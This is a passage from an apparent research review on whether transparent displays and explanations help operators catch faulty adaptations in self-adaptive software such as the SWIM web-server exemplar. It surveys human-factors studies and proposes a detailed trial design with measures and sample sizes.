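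The first ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues is closer to that situation. Navigation rules generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn is sometimes safer. Students in an earlier study had resisted advice to turn left, so the researchers added the rules to the aid's calculation and told 72 new students that they had done so. From this, a student could infer that there was a good reason to break the usual rule, but couldn't tell whether a particular recommendation was one of the aid's mistakes.

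The new students followed 61% of correct advice to turn left. The paper gives the earlier study's rate as 63% in its introduction and 48% in its results, so it is unclear whether the rate increased. Even if it did, the explanation may not have been the cause, because the researchers had changed the aid's calculation as well as the instructions. Within the new experiment, students followed 72% of correct recommendations to turn and 68% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They followed wrong advice less often than students in the earlier study, who followed it 85% of the time, but the changed calculation could also explain that difference.

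Explanations that people can verify may do better. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people interpreted chest X-rays with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, people with verifiable explanations accepted it without checking in 31.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people without explanations. They checked and then rejected it in 25.0% of cases, compared with 17.3%. However, the researchers counted opening an "evidence card" as checking, and only the group with explanations had these cards, so part of the difference in checking comes from how it was measured.

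For SWIM, "All checks have passed" would only give the operator a reason to agree. A message the operator could check might read, "Response time is 0.1 seconds and hasn't changed for 25 minutes. Requests have risen by 50% in that time." The figure for requests has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the response-time sensor. For the outdated capacity model, the software could show the rate it assumes each server can handle, 12 requests a second, next to the highest rate it has recently measured. In both cases the operator would see the contradiction in the approval request and wouldn't have to look for it on another graph.

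### Who uses the explanation

Some operators may not read an explanation. In part of each experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between low and high transparency on every mission, hoping that people who had asked for the details would study them more carefully. Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Decisions were no more accurate when participants had the choice than with either fixed display.

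In the first experiment, students chose high transparency for missions they had rated as harder, at 5.5 out of 10 on average compared with 3.9. Whether the stakes were high or low made no significant difference. This is a problem for a "Why?" button in SWIM, because removing a server when response times look excellent seems like an easy decision. Operators would probably leave the explanation closed when they most needed to examine the data.

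People also differ in how much they gain from the same explanation. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants did the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency improved accuracy for those with higher attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions, but didn't benefit those with lower attention control. A detailed explanation could therefore raise a team's average while leaving some operators no better at supervising. Researchers testing SWIM could measure attention control beforehand and balance it between groups, so that an explanation doesn't appear better just because the group using it was more focused.

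Trust is a poor substitute for such measurements. In the first ship experiment, students who trusted the aid more tended to follow it more, but the correlation was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in following the aid.

### From frequent errors to rare ones

These experiments make people warier than normal work does. When a quarter of recommendations are wrong, the first wrong one comes at about the fourth mission on average, before anyone could grow complacent. Participants also learn after every mission whether the adviser was right. In the second ship experiment, students followed the aid on 81% of the easiest problems and 64% of the hardest, probably because feedback had taught them where it tended to fail. By contrast, a SWIM operator who approves a bad server removal may only see response times stay at a reassuring 0.1 seconds.

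Operators may therefore reject wrong recommendations less often in real supervision than in the laboratory. The drop in correct rejections from 76% to 65% as the adviser became more reliable suggests this, but even the reliable adviser gave inaccurate information on one mission in ten, so extending the trend to an adviser that fails once a month would be guesswork. In the AutoCAMS trials, people also responded differently to a first wrong diagnosis than to a later one.

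The errors also differ because each vehicle mission is a separate problem, so a participant who misses an error learns of it and then starts a new mission. In SWIM, a stuck sensor produces a series of related wrong proposals, and the evidence against them grows as traffic rises, so the operator has more than one chance to notice the fault.

Students' inexperience could distort the results in either direction. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, high transparency made no difference in the first block of 50 missions, but in the last block, people with high transparency were faster and had a higher $d'$ than those with low transparency. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much a detailed display helps practised operators. Professionals may also recognise an implausible reading that a student would accept, or they may skip an explanation because they have read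 the same words hundreds of times.

For a trial in which operators approve SWIM's adaptations, the vehicle task is most useful for comparing many versions of an explanation cheaply. Researchers could then test the best one or two with trained operators, who would first see a long run of sound proposals and would not be told after each decision whether they were right. The first faulty proposal should come in an episode that continues if the operator approves it, so that researchers can also record whether the operator later withdraws approval.

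## Transparent displays and the supervision of automation already acting

When software acts without asking for approval, the operator gets no prompt to make a decision. By the time a SWIM operator reads why the software removed a server, the server is already gone and another removal may be coming. The operator must also divide attention between the explanation and the graphs that would reveal a fault. Studies of this situation have often found that transparent displays improve people's understanding of the automation. But few have made the automation itself fail, so there is much less evidence that the displays help people catch its faults.

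### What the 2022 review supports

A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues searched two decades of research for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Participants judged the automation's proposals in six of these, supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary in five, and only watched it in the remaining six.

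For the five supervision papers, the reviewers report better awareness, lower workload and better performance with more transparency. In two of them, people supervised uncrewed aircraft and steered them away from hazards. Awareness improved and workload fell when an aircraft displayed its past, present and projected path, or sent messages about which parts of the flight it could handle. The hazards came from the surroundings, though, not from an aircraft acting on false data.

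Another supervision experiment came closer to testing whether people catch faulty automation, because participants had to put a robot back on its track whenever it strayed. Some participants received messages such as "I see an obstacle on the left, so I will turn right", and others received the same messages with "in order to avoid a collision" added. The longer messages raised workload, apparently because there was more to read, but made no difference to awareness or performance. This is a weak test of transparency, since most people could guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle.

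The six experiments in which people only watched provide almost no evidence about catching faults. Only one measured performance, and in that one transparency made little difference to how well people spotted targets in the surroundings while they watched a robotic squad member.

Nine of the 17 papers measured awareness. Some found an improvement and others no effect, and one found an improvement with SAGAT but not with the self-rating scale SART. Twelve of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Because the papers reported their statistics unevenly, the reviewers could not pool the results and instead listed whether each measure rose, fell or stayed the same, so a null result from 10 people counts the same as one from 176.

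"More transparent" also has no fixed meaning. Eight of the 17 papers used the U.S. Army model from 2014, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that researchers have put different information at the same level of the model, even within the laboratory that developed it.

The review therefore supports the claim that showing people what automation is doing often helps them understand it and usually doesn't overload them, since only two studies found a higher workload. But the review doesn't establish that a supervisor with a transparent display will notice when the automation is wrong.

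### Three experiments with nuclear crews

The fifth supervision paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), has the most realistic setting. It reports three experiments in which licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant.

In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, while the operators ran the plant and dealt with upsets. The transparent versions showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, added displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and announced what the automation was doing. Operators with these displays responded faster to minor and major upsets. They also noticed more deviations, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex.

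Awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken messages covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. The researchers measured awareness with SART, which relies on self-ratings, so the faster responses and extra detections are better evidence that the displays helped.

The third experiment automated much more of the work. A plant-wide agent carried out a start-up from cold, while the operators monitored it and intervened when the sequence was interrupted. Without transparency, they had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's measurements. Transparency added displays that listed the agent's past and current activities, its current step, the actions still to come and any alerts.

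These displays brought no clear benefit. Operators' awareness, workload, task completion and self-rated performance were no different with them than without. Operators with the displays verified less information, which is hard to count as efficiency because they also detected fewer deviations in the plant.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component-level automation, but they warn against assuming that it also works for agents. SWIM's software is closer to an agent because it selects a change and carries it out. An operator who knows exactly which step the software has reached may still not know whether the website is performing adequately.

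### Why the agent displays may have failed

van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two reasons for the third result. The operators had to watch the agent and the plant at the same time, which may have been too much, and the separate displays may have drawn their eyes away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues similarly cite a 2009 simulator experiment from this work as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

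Having a separate display can't by itself have caused the harm, because the component-level experiments also included some dedicated displays. Placement is an appealing explanation because designers can easily change it. In SWIM, a note saying "software removed one server" could appear beside the graph of server load, so an operator would see the adaptation and its effect together. A separate activity log would take the operator away from that graph.

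The type of automation and the operators' role also changed between the experiments. Operators ran the plant themselves in the first two and mostly watched in the third. The third experiment measured awareness with the Process Overview Measure instead of SART. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the agent and the information the same and vary only where the information appears.

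A simple model shows how an explanation display can slow detection even when everything on it is true. Suppose an operator checks the independent graphs at regular intervals of $\Delta$ seconds, and each check has a probability $p$ of revealing the fault. A fault that begins at a random moment waits half an interval for the first check, on average, and then one more interval for every check that fails. The average detection time is

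$$T = \Delta\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the operator can spend 20 seconds of each minute on SWIM and each check takes 5 seconds, there is time for a check every 15 seconds. With $p$ at 0.3, the average detection time is then 42.5 seconds. If reading explanations takes up half of the 20 seconds, the checks come every 30 seconds and the average doubles to 85 seconds. To keep the average at 42.5 seconds, the explanations would have to raise $p$ from 0.3 to about 0.52. An explanation that shows the request rate next to the response time might do that, but one that repeats the stuck reading would probably lower $p$.

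Hiding the automation saves the attention a display would take, but can be much worse. Skraaning and colleagues describe how Boeing left the system behind the two 737 MAX crashes out of the flight crew manual and the transition training because it assumed pilots would never need to deal with it. They speculate that the system might have been safe to run in the background if it had needed consistent readings from several sensors. Electronic stability control in cars, however, corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and few drivers would benefit from a display about it.

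The same remedy could work in SWIM. The software could compare its response-time reading with a second measurement and alert the operator only when the two disagreed, which would require almost no attention on an ordinary day. Researchers testing explanations should perhaps compare them with such an alert, since an explanation may help operators more than no explanation but less than the alert would.

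### Better understanding with no fault to find

Several later studies measured how transparency affects people's understanding without asking them to catch faulty automation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) showed 34 ship navigators 16 traffic situations and asked them to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Four versions of the display varied in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data they showed.

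More transparency improved awareness without raising workload. Heavy traffic generally reduced awareness, but navigators with transparent displays still understood the system's reasoning (Level 2). However, navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical work. A few extra seconds would hardly matter for one server removal in SWIM, since a new server takes a minute to start. They would matter more if the software adapted many times an hour and the operator had other work.

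Operators may also understand what the automation is doing and still not intervene. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that adding layers of information didn't raise all three levels of awareness evenly, and they noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen. In SWIM, an operator who can see the software's next three steps might likewise feel well informed and let it carry on.

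Expertise can reverse the effect of explanations. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja and colleagues used awareness queries to test explanations of a robot teammate's decisions as a person and the robot built a house in Minecraft. Explanations improved awareness. In a second experiment, they helped novices work with the robot, although the extra information also burdened them. Experts performed worse with explanations than without. The researchers think experts gained too little from the explanations to make up for the attention they required. Although participants were cooperating with the robot rather than looking for its faults, the result is a reason to doubt that a display that helps students will help the engineers who run a website every day.

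A U.S. Army trial shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 Army aviators do four computer tasks at once, with software that could take over a task when it estimated their workload was too high. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds behind the software's decisions. The software either took over by itself or only suggested doing so.

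The report concludes that the panel raised workload and lowered awareness, and it recommends hiding the automation's reasoning by default. It is weak evidence for that recommendation because the average scores only partly support its conclusion. On the freeze-probe questions, comprehension fell from about 0.78 without the panel to 0.70 with it, but projection rose from about 0.29 to 0.63. Scores for multitasking and monitoring warning lights were also better with the panel. The report reverses the sign of some performance scores and combines many measures in its main analysis, which may explain why its conclusion differs from the averages.

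Approval had a clearer effect. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 when the aviators decided whether to hand over a task and 0.64 when the software decided for them. One question was about which tasks the software had recently performed, which a person who has just pressed the switch can easily remember. SWIM operators who never approve anything may also lose track of what the software has changed. But the Army trial didn't measure whether anyone detected a failure, so it can't show how losing track would affect detection.

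### Silent failures on the road

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, injected faults into automation that was already acting. They put 48 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that occasionally failed to detect a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and raised no alarm. Each driver had one of four displays projected onto the view of the road: no extra information, coloured boxes around detected objects, a green line for the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the green line ran through it.

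Drivers could check these displays against the world, because they could see a pedestrian through the windscreen and notice that there was no box. Someone supervising SWIM has no such direct view. An equivalent display would show the readings the software is using beside an independent measurement of the same thing.

Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness higher than drivers with no extra information did. The planned path raised trust. Drivers with both displays also had more trust, but they rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes did, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered.

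Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures listed in the summary of results, although 48 drivers with six failures each should have produced 288 failures. Wang and colleagues report from a mediation analysis that all three displays improved takeovers through awareness and had no significant direct effect. The table shows the sum of the effect through awareness and the direct effect. A positive sum means that drivers with the display were more likely to take over than drivers with no extra information.

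| Display | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

These estimates suggest that displaying the planned path raised drivers' awareness but did not make them more likely to take over. The direct effects are very imprecise (the interval for the planned path runs from about −1.00 to 0.31), so the path may have helped or done harm.

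Even the effect through awareness is doubtful, because drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, knowing the outcome may have influenced their ratings.

Drivers also had reason to expect the failures, since each practised on one and then met six more, at most about five minutes apart. The researchers classed takeovers at other times as errors but analysed only the success and timing of takeovers during the failures. A display that made drivers so nervous that they braked even when nothing was wrong could therefore have scored well.

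### Is transparency a free lunch?

More automation tends to help while it works and to hurt when it fails. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) proposes that transparency could remove the harm without reducing the benefit, and calls this a possible "free lunch". He gives two reasons why people lose track of automated work: they remember less about actions they didn't take themselves, and they can't see what the automation is doing. Giving some of the work back to people would address the memory problem, but it would also give up some of the benefit of automating. A better display lets people see what the automation is doing while leaving it in place.

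His main evidence comes from experiments by Trapsilawati and colleagues, with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. It was right for several blocks of traffic, then gave advice that would have sent one of the two aircraft towards a third. Half of the participants had a side view of the traffic that showed altitudes, in addition to the usual radar view from above. Their routine performance was slightly better, their awareness scores were higher, and their performance dropped much less when the aid first failed.

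This is good evidence that a display can protect people against a first failure without impairing routine work. It doesn't settle the question for SWIM, for two reasons. The participants could accept or reject each recommendation, so they knew when there was something to check. The side view also showed where the aircraft were, including the one the aid had overlooked, but did not explain the aid's reasoning.

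Wickens uses the term transparency for both an explanation of what the automation is doing and why, and a clear picture of the raw data it is processing. Neither would expose the stuck sensor, because the raw data is the false reading of 0.1 seconds. In SWIM, a graph of request rate and server load would resemble the side view, and a designer could add one without including any explanation.

Another experiment in the same talk used automation that acted by itself. An autopilot moved a robotic arm correctly on six trials. On the seventh, it followed false coordinates towards a table, and the warning that should have sounded near obstacles also failed. This failure is very similar to a stuck sensor, but the experiment didn't vary transparency. Wickens says the full experiment remains to be done.

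The table sets out how near each study comes to it.

| Study | Did the automation act without approval? | What people had to catch | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Yes | Upsets in the plant | Detection, response time, awareness |
| van de Merwe and colleagues, navigators | No, people interpreted its plans | Nothing | Awareness, workload, time to comprehend |
| Paleja and colleagues | Yes, as a teammate | Nothing | Awareness, team performance |
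| Vogl and colleagues | In half the sessions | Nothing that was scored as a failure | Awareness, workload, trust |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Silent failures of the automation | Takeovers, self-rated awareness |
| Wickens, air traffic | No | Wrong advice, first failure | Conflicts resolved, awareness |

Only the driving study compared displays of differing transparency for automation that acted by itself and had faults. It didn't measure whether the displays made ordinary driving harder, so it could test only half of the proposal. Two of the other studies give reason to expect drawbacks, because the navigators took longer to understand a system that showed its reasoning and the nuclear crews with the agent displays missed more deviations.

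In SWIM, any drawbacks of a transparent display would appear when nothing is wrong, as slower work on other tasks or as needless reversals of sound adaptations. To test whether transparency helps without these drawbacks, a trial would have to measure both over a long run of sound adaptations before introducing a stuck sensor.

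## Testing explanations of self-adaptive software

In early 2023, Metzger and colleagues ran a user study on SWIM. They gave software engineers a dashboard that explains the decisions of a learning-based SWIM controller, then asked them about the reasons for those decisions. The engineers did well, but they never had to spot a wrong decision. A trial of oversight would have to include wrong decisions, and parts of its design can be taken from studies of a delivery robot and a simulated Mars landing.

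### A dashboard for a learning-based controller

The controller learns by trial and error and stores what it has learned in a neural network, so nobody can read its reasons directly. Feit and colleagues, who designed the dashboard, split the controller into three sub-agents, one each for user satisfaction, revenue and running cost. Each sub-agent estimates how good every possible adaptation would be for its own goal. The controller adds up the estimates for each adaptation and picks the one with the highest total. The dashboard shows engineers which goal most influenced a decision and which adaptation scored highest for another goal. To avoid overwhelming them, it highlights only some decisions, such as those where a sub-agent's estimates strongly favour a different adaptation.

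This selection could hide a stuck sensor. Suppose the sensor reports a response time of 0.1 seconds when the true time is 1.5 seconds. The satisfaction sub-agent assigns 2.1 to keeping a server and 2.0 to removing it, while the cost sub-agent assigns 0 and 0.4. Removal has the higher total, 2.4 to 2.1, and there is hardly any disagreement to highlight. With the true response time, the satisfaction sub-agent might assign 1.2 to keeping the server and 0.5 to removing it, and the server would stay.

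Fifty-four people completed the study, an online questionnaire with eight single-choice tasks about a short stretch of SWIM's activity. They answered 76% of the tasks correctly, compared with 21% expected from guessing. Tasks about why the controller had preferred one action to another were among the hardest. One of these took two minutes on average, and 61% of people got it right. Participants' ratings of the dashboard's usefulness were 64% positive and 15% negative.

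The 76% may be too high for engineers in general, because another 23 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it. Some of them may have found the tasks too hard. Only about six of the 54 worked in industry, and most of the rest were students or researchers. The 22 who correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory material scored 82% on the tasks.

### Why oversight remained unmeasured

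Metzger and colleagues chose not to include a comparison group. They argued that engineers without the dashboard could only guess, so any difference between the groups would only reflect an unfair test. This is reasonable for some of the questions, since nobody can tell from a graph of server numbers which sub-agent had the most influence. But it also means that the tasks tested whether people could read the dashboard. This differs from supervising SWIM, where an operator without explanations can still compare the request rate with the response time. A fair comparison would use a task that both groups could do, such as deciding whether to reverse a server removal.

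The version published in 2024 adds a control group. Metzger and colleagues divided 73 software engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it, and also recorded how confident the engineers were in their answers and which parts of the dashboard they used. This makes it a better test of whether the dashboard improves understanding. But the questions were still about how the controller makes decisions, and an engineer could answer all of them correctly and miss a stuck sensor.

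Static questions also remove much of the difficulty of supervision, because people don't have to decide when to look or what to look at, and the situation doesn't change while they think. Cleland-Huang and colleagues, who work with emergency-response drones, point out that a snapshot of a live system goes stale within seconds. They recommend displays that update continuously and include a history of actions. In SWIM, the software could remove another server in the two minutes that people spent on one task.

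### Judging whether a plan is right

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) came closer to measuring oversight. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models a series of decisions with uncertain results.) A robot had to deliver a package while limiting its travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Each participant received a price list, such as $1 per second of travel, that set the priorities they were to use. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned its route with different priorities, much as SWIM would if someone had entered the wrong weight for user satisfaction. Participants had to say whether the route was the best one for their price list.

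The 49 people in the control group saw the robot's route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Another 50 people also saw up to three alternative routes, each with an explanation in a fixed form. For example, the robot might state that it could arrive five minutes sooner by another route, but that the time saved was not worth the 0.4 additional collisions expected.

With these explanations, the odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds exaggerate the difference in probability, so it helps to convert them. The researchers' statistical model implies roughly these rates for a typical person and question:

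| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a route that fits the price list | 68% | 89% |
| Rejects a route that doesn't fit | 44% | 75% |

If rejecting an unsuitable route counts as a hit, $d'$ rises from about 0.3 to 1.9 with explanations, while $c$ stays at about 0.3. The explanations therefore seem to have helped people tell good routes from bad ones without making them more inclined to object. This calculation relies on the model's assumption that explanations improved the odds of a correct judgment equally for both kinds of route. Sukkerd and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference. People judged the unsuitable routes less accurately than the suitable ones but were equally confident about both.

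This result is much better than those of the vehicle experiments, where more transparency rarely helped people reject wrong advice. The robot's explanations probably helped more because they contained the comparison people needed. Suppose the price list puts a collision at $200. The alternative route saves five minutes, worth $300, and adds 0.4 collisions, which cost $80, so the robot should have taken it.

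But the robot's estimates were reliable, so participants had no reason to check them. In SWIM, a stuck sensor would distort the figures for every alternative.

The study also can't show whether people needed the robot's reasons. The control group never saw the alternative routes, so the explanation group had more data as well as more explanation. A third group could have seen the alternatives and their figures without the robot's reasons for rejecting them.

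### Data without reasons

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested what people can do with information about the situation when an AI adviser does not explain its recommendations. Participants played a mission commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the local weather and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Others went straight to the proposed landing path. Everyone gave their own judgment, then saw the adviser's, then made a final decision. The adviser was always right for 90 participants. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition the researchers had not revealed.

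People who saw information about the situation made better initial and final judgments, and were better at working out when the adviser would fail. This suggests that some of the benefit attributed to explanations may come from the data in them. But the comparison group had no such information, so the experiment can't show whether data alone works as well as data with reasons.

A trial with SWIM could answer that question by comparing three displays. The table shows what each would contain when the stuck sensor causes the second wrong removal.

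| Display | Text beside the adaptation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Removed one server. |
| Raw data | Removed one server. Response time: 0.1 s. Limit: 0.75 s. Requests per second: 90 (half an hour ago: 60). Servers: 8. |
| Explanation | Removed one server to save money. Even with 90 requests a second, up from 60 half an hour ago, response time is 0.1 seconds, well under the limit of 0.75. The site now has 8 servers. |

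The raw data and the explanation contain the same figures, including the evidence of the fault. An operator who sees the raw data may wonder why a 50% increase in requests has not changed the response time, but the explanation presents this as good news. If operators catch more faults with the raw data than with the explanation, the reasons given in the explanation have hindered them. If they catch equally many with both, and more than with the plain message, they benefited from the figures but not from the reasons.

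For this comparison to work, the raw-data display has to contain exactly the same figures as the explanation. The two texts should appear in the same place at the same moment. All operators should also have the usual graphs, including one of how busy the servers are, which none of the three texts mentions.

The explanations should also take as long to appear as they would in real use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of generating what-if explanations, which describe a similar situation in which the software would have acted differently. The software in the study moves bicycles between hire stations. Three of the methods took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth took less than a millisecond after many hours of preparation, but 18% of its explanations broke basic rules, such as that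 a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The researchers calculated these figures without involving any operators. A trial that displayed the slowest method's explanations instantly would make the method seem more useful than it is, because in the earlier timing example the operator had corrected the stuck-sensor fault 110 seconds after the first wrong removal.

If a language model writes the explanations, its wording may vary each time. Researchers could generate one explanation for each adaptation in advance and check every statement in it against the simulator's log. Otherwise, operators in the same group would read different explanations, and some might contain unplanned errors.

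### Testing false explanations

A trial with only true explanations would miss the case where explanations are most likely to do harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites substantial evidence that explaining recommendations can lead people to accept incorrect ones. In self-adaptive software, an explanation can be false whether the adaptation is faulty or sound.

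| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound adaptation | The software removes a server at night and correctly reports that traffic has fallen | The software removes the same server, and the text wrongly blames a hardware problem |
| Faulty adaptation | Someone has entered the wrong weight on user satisfaction, and the explanation lists it | The response-time sensor is stuck, and the explanation repeats its reading |

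Pairing a sound adaptation with a false explanation is particularly relevant when language models write the explanations, because they can give a plausible reason that isn't the software's real one. The operator should leave the adaptation in place and report the false explanation. If operators reverse the adaptation when shown the explanation but accept it when shown the raw data, they are judging the text rather than the state of the website.

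Two faults from the catalogue are enough for the main comparison. Half of the operators would face the stuck sensor, and the other half would face the outdated capacity model, which leaves the sensor readings correct. If the explanation includes the capacity the software assumes, the raw-data display has to show it too.

Researchers should also avoid testing only the adaptations that the explanation tool treats as important. Gajcin and colleagues explained 100 of the 306 situations their software encountered, choosing those where the best and worst actions differed most. The dashboard for SWIM similarly highlights decisions on which the sub-agents disagree. Both methods rely on the software's own estimates, so removing a server because of a stuck sensor may look routine. The trial should still include such an adaptation, without an explanation if the real tool would give none.

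### Running the session

A session of about three hours could follow this plan.

| Stage | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 45 minutes | Operators learn the goals, graphs and controls, and run the website by hand |
| Routine work | 60 minutes | The software makes 20 sound adaptations while operators also answer customers' emails |
| First fault | Up to 20 minutes | The sensor sticks, or the capacity model becomes outdated |
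| Questions | 10 minutes | The screens go blank and operators answer queries |
| Later faults | 40 minutes | Operators face other faults mixed with sound adaptations |
| Prompted search | 10 minutes | Operators look for the first fault in a recording, knowing that it contains one |

Training should end with a test, and researchers should assign people to displays only after they pass. Sukkerd and colleagues excluded only 7 of their 106 participants for giving invalid answers during the experiment, but excluding people after they have used different displays can make the groups unequal. If a confusing explanation caused weaker operators to fail a check, removing them would make the explanation look better than it is.

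Operators should know that the software can make mistakes, as they would in a real job. They shouldn't know when a fault will occur or that the trial is mainly about detecting one. Practising on a failed adaptation would be good training, but the trial could then no longer show how operators respond to the first failure they see.

False interventions can be measured by counting how often operators intervene in sound adaptations during the routine hour. These adaptations include server removals with almost the same messages as those shown during the fault. Sound adaptations with false explanations should come later, among the other faults, because an obviously wrong explanation during the routine hour could put operators on guard.

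The prompted search helps explain why operators miss faults. If an operator finds the fault in a recording within a minute, they had the skill to catch it and probably weren't looking. An operator who still can't find it may need better training more than a better explanation. The recording should use different traffic so that operators can't rely on memory of the earlier episode.

### Recording what operators do

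The simulator should keep one log of the true state of the website, the readings the software received, the texts it displayed and everything the operator did. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues describe a suitable structure in *History-Aware Explanations*. They built it for software that manages copies of data on a network of servers. It links each decision to the observations and reasoning behind it and records whether the software or a person made it. Researchers could then trace a mistaken correction back to what the operator had seen.

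| Measure | What to record in SWIM |
|---|---|
| Verification | Whether and when the operator opens the server-load graph after a removal |
| Detection latency | Time from the first wrong removal to the first sign of noticing |
| Intervention | Which control the operator uses, when, and the reason they give |
| Recovery | Time until pages load within the limit again, and the harm avoided |
| False intervention | Any sound adaptation that the operator overrides |

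Measuring verification takes particular care because the groups see different displays. The raw data and the explanation both show the request rate, but operators with the plain message have to open a graph to see it. Counting visits to that graph would make the plain-message group look more careful. Visits to the server-load graph are a better measure because operators in every group have to open it.

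After each intervention, whether or not it was correct, the operator should state the reason in one sentence. Asking only after correct interventions would reveal that the operator had found a real fault. Operators should be able to answer quickly, perhaps aloud, because they might otherwise avoid intervening. Raters who don't know which display the operator used can decide whether the reason fits the fault.

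### Keeping the questions from giving the fault away

Srivastava and colleagues used questions as part of their treatment, to make people process the information they were shown. Some participants only viewed the information about the Mars landing, while others also had to answer a question about each part of it, such as how the weather was near the landing site. Questions in a SWIM trial could also make operators process what they see, so an operator who has just answered one about traffic may notice that the response time looks wrong.

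Researchers should therefore query most operators after the first fault has ended. They need a separate group to find out what operators understood before intervening.

This group could have 30 extra operators for each display, all facing the stuck sensor. The simulation would freeze once, 30 seconds after the second wrong removal, and then continue. The freeze can come at a fixed moment because operators who experience only one can't learn a pattern. Researchers could use the operators' answers to measure how the displays affect understanding, and to check whether those who understood the fault went on to correct it.

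Comparing these operators with the others would also show how much the questions affect detection. Suppose 75% of operators who answer queries catch the stuck sensor, compared with 55% of those who don't. The questions would then have helped some operators catch the fault, so only the 55% would be a fair estimate for a normal shift. With 90 questioned operators and 279 others, the estimate of this difference would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points.

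The wording of the queries can also favour one display. Metzger and colleagues withheld the scoring formula so that participants had to work out the controller's goals from the dashboard. That was a sensible way to test whether the dashboard communicates those goals, but in a comparison with operators who have no explanation, a question about them would only show that people can read what the dashboard displays.

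| Query to avoid | Problem | Better query |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the software remove a server? | The explanation contains the answer | Was the website able to spare that server? |
| What is the response time? | Two displays contain the false reading | Are users waiting longer than they were ten minutes ago? |
| How many requests arrive each second? | Two displays contain the number | Is each server handling more requests than ten minutes ago? |

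The better queries require operators to combine facts or look beyond the text. Researchers can test queries beforehand by giving a few people the explanations but no access to the website. If these readers can answer a query correctly, the text contains the answer and researchers should replace the query. The readers will probably get the query about waiting times wrong when the sensor is stuck, which is acceptable because the trial is meant to find out whether operators with the full display make the same mistake.

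### The main result and what would count against the explanation

With so many measures, one is likely to favour the explanation by chance, so researchers should choose a primary outcome before they begin. The most useful one is the proportion of operators who catch the first fault. To count as catching it, an operator must stop the wrong removals within 15 minutes of the first one and give a reason that fits, such as that the pages must be slower than the reading shows. Someone who stops the removals only because they dislike removals in general doesn't count.

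The primary comparison is between how often operators catch the stuck sensor with the explanation and with the raw data. If operators with the explanation catch it significantly less often, this counts against the explanation, even if they like it and score well on questions about the software. Better detection of the outdated capacity model wouldn't cancel this result, because nobody knows in advance which fault will occur. But it would be a reason to keep the explanation and add an independent check on the sensor.

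Comparing the explanation only with the plain message would be too easy a test. If 50% of operators catch the fault with the plain message and 70% catch it with either the explanation or a list of four or five numbers, the explanation is better than the plain message but no better than the list. A company could then leave out the reasons and avoid the cost of generating them.

A result with no significant difference needs more caution. If 60% of operators catch the fault with each display and each group has 93 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points. This rules out a benefit of 20 points, but a benefit or a harm of 10 points remains possible. Researchers should decide beforehand what size of benefit would be too small to matter.

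The most important secondary result is the rate of false interventions.

### How many operators the trial needs

Each operator has only one first failure, so the primary outcome provides a single yes or no per person. For catch rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with mean $\bar p$, the number of operators needed in each group is approximately

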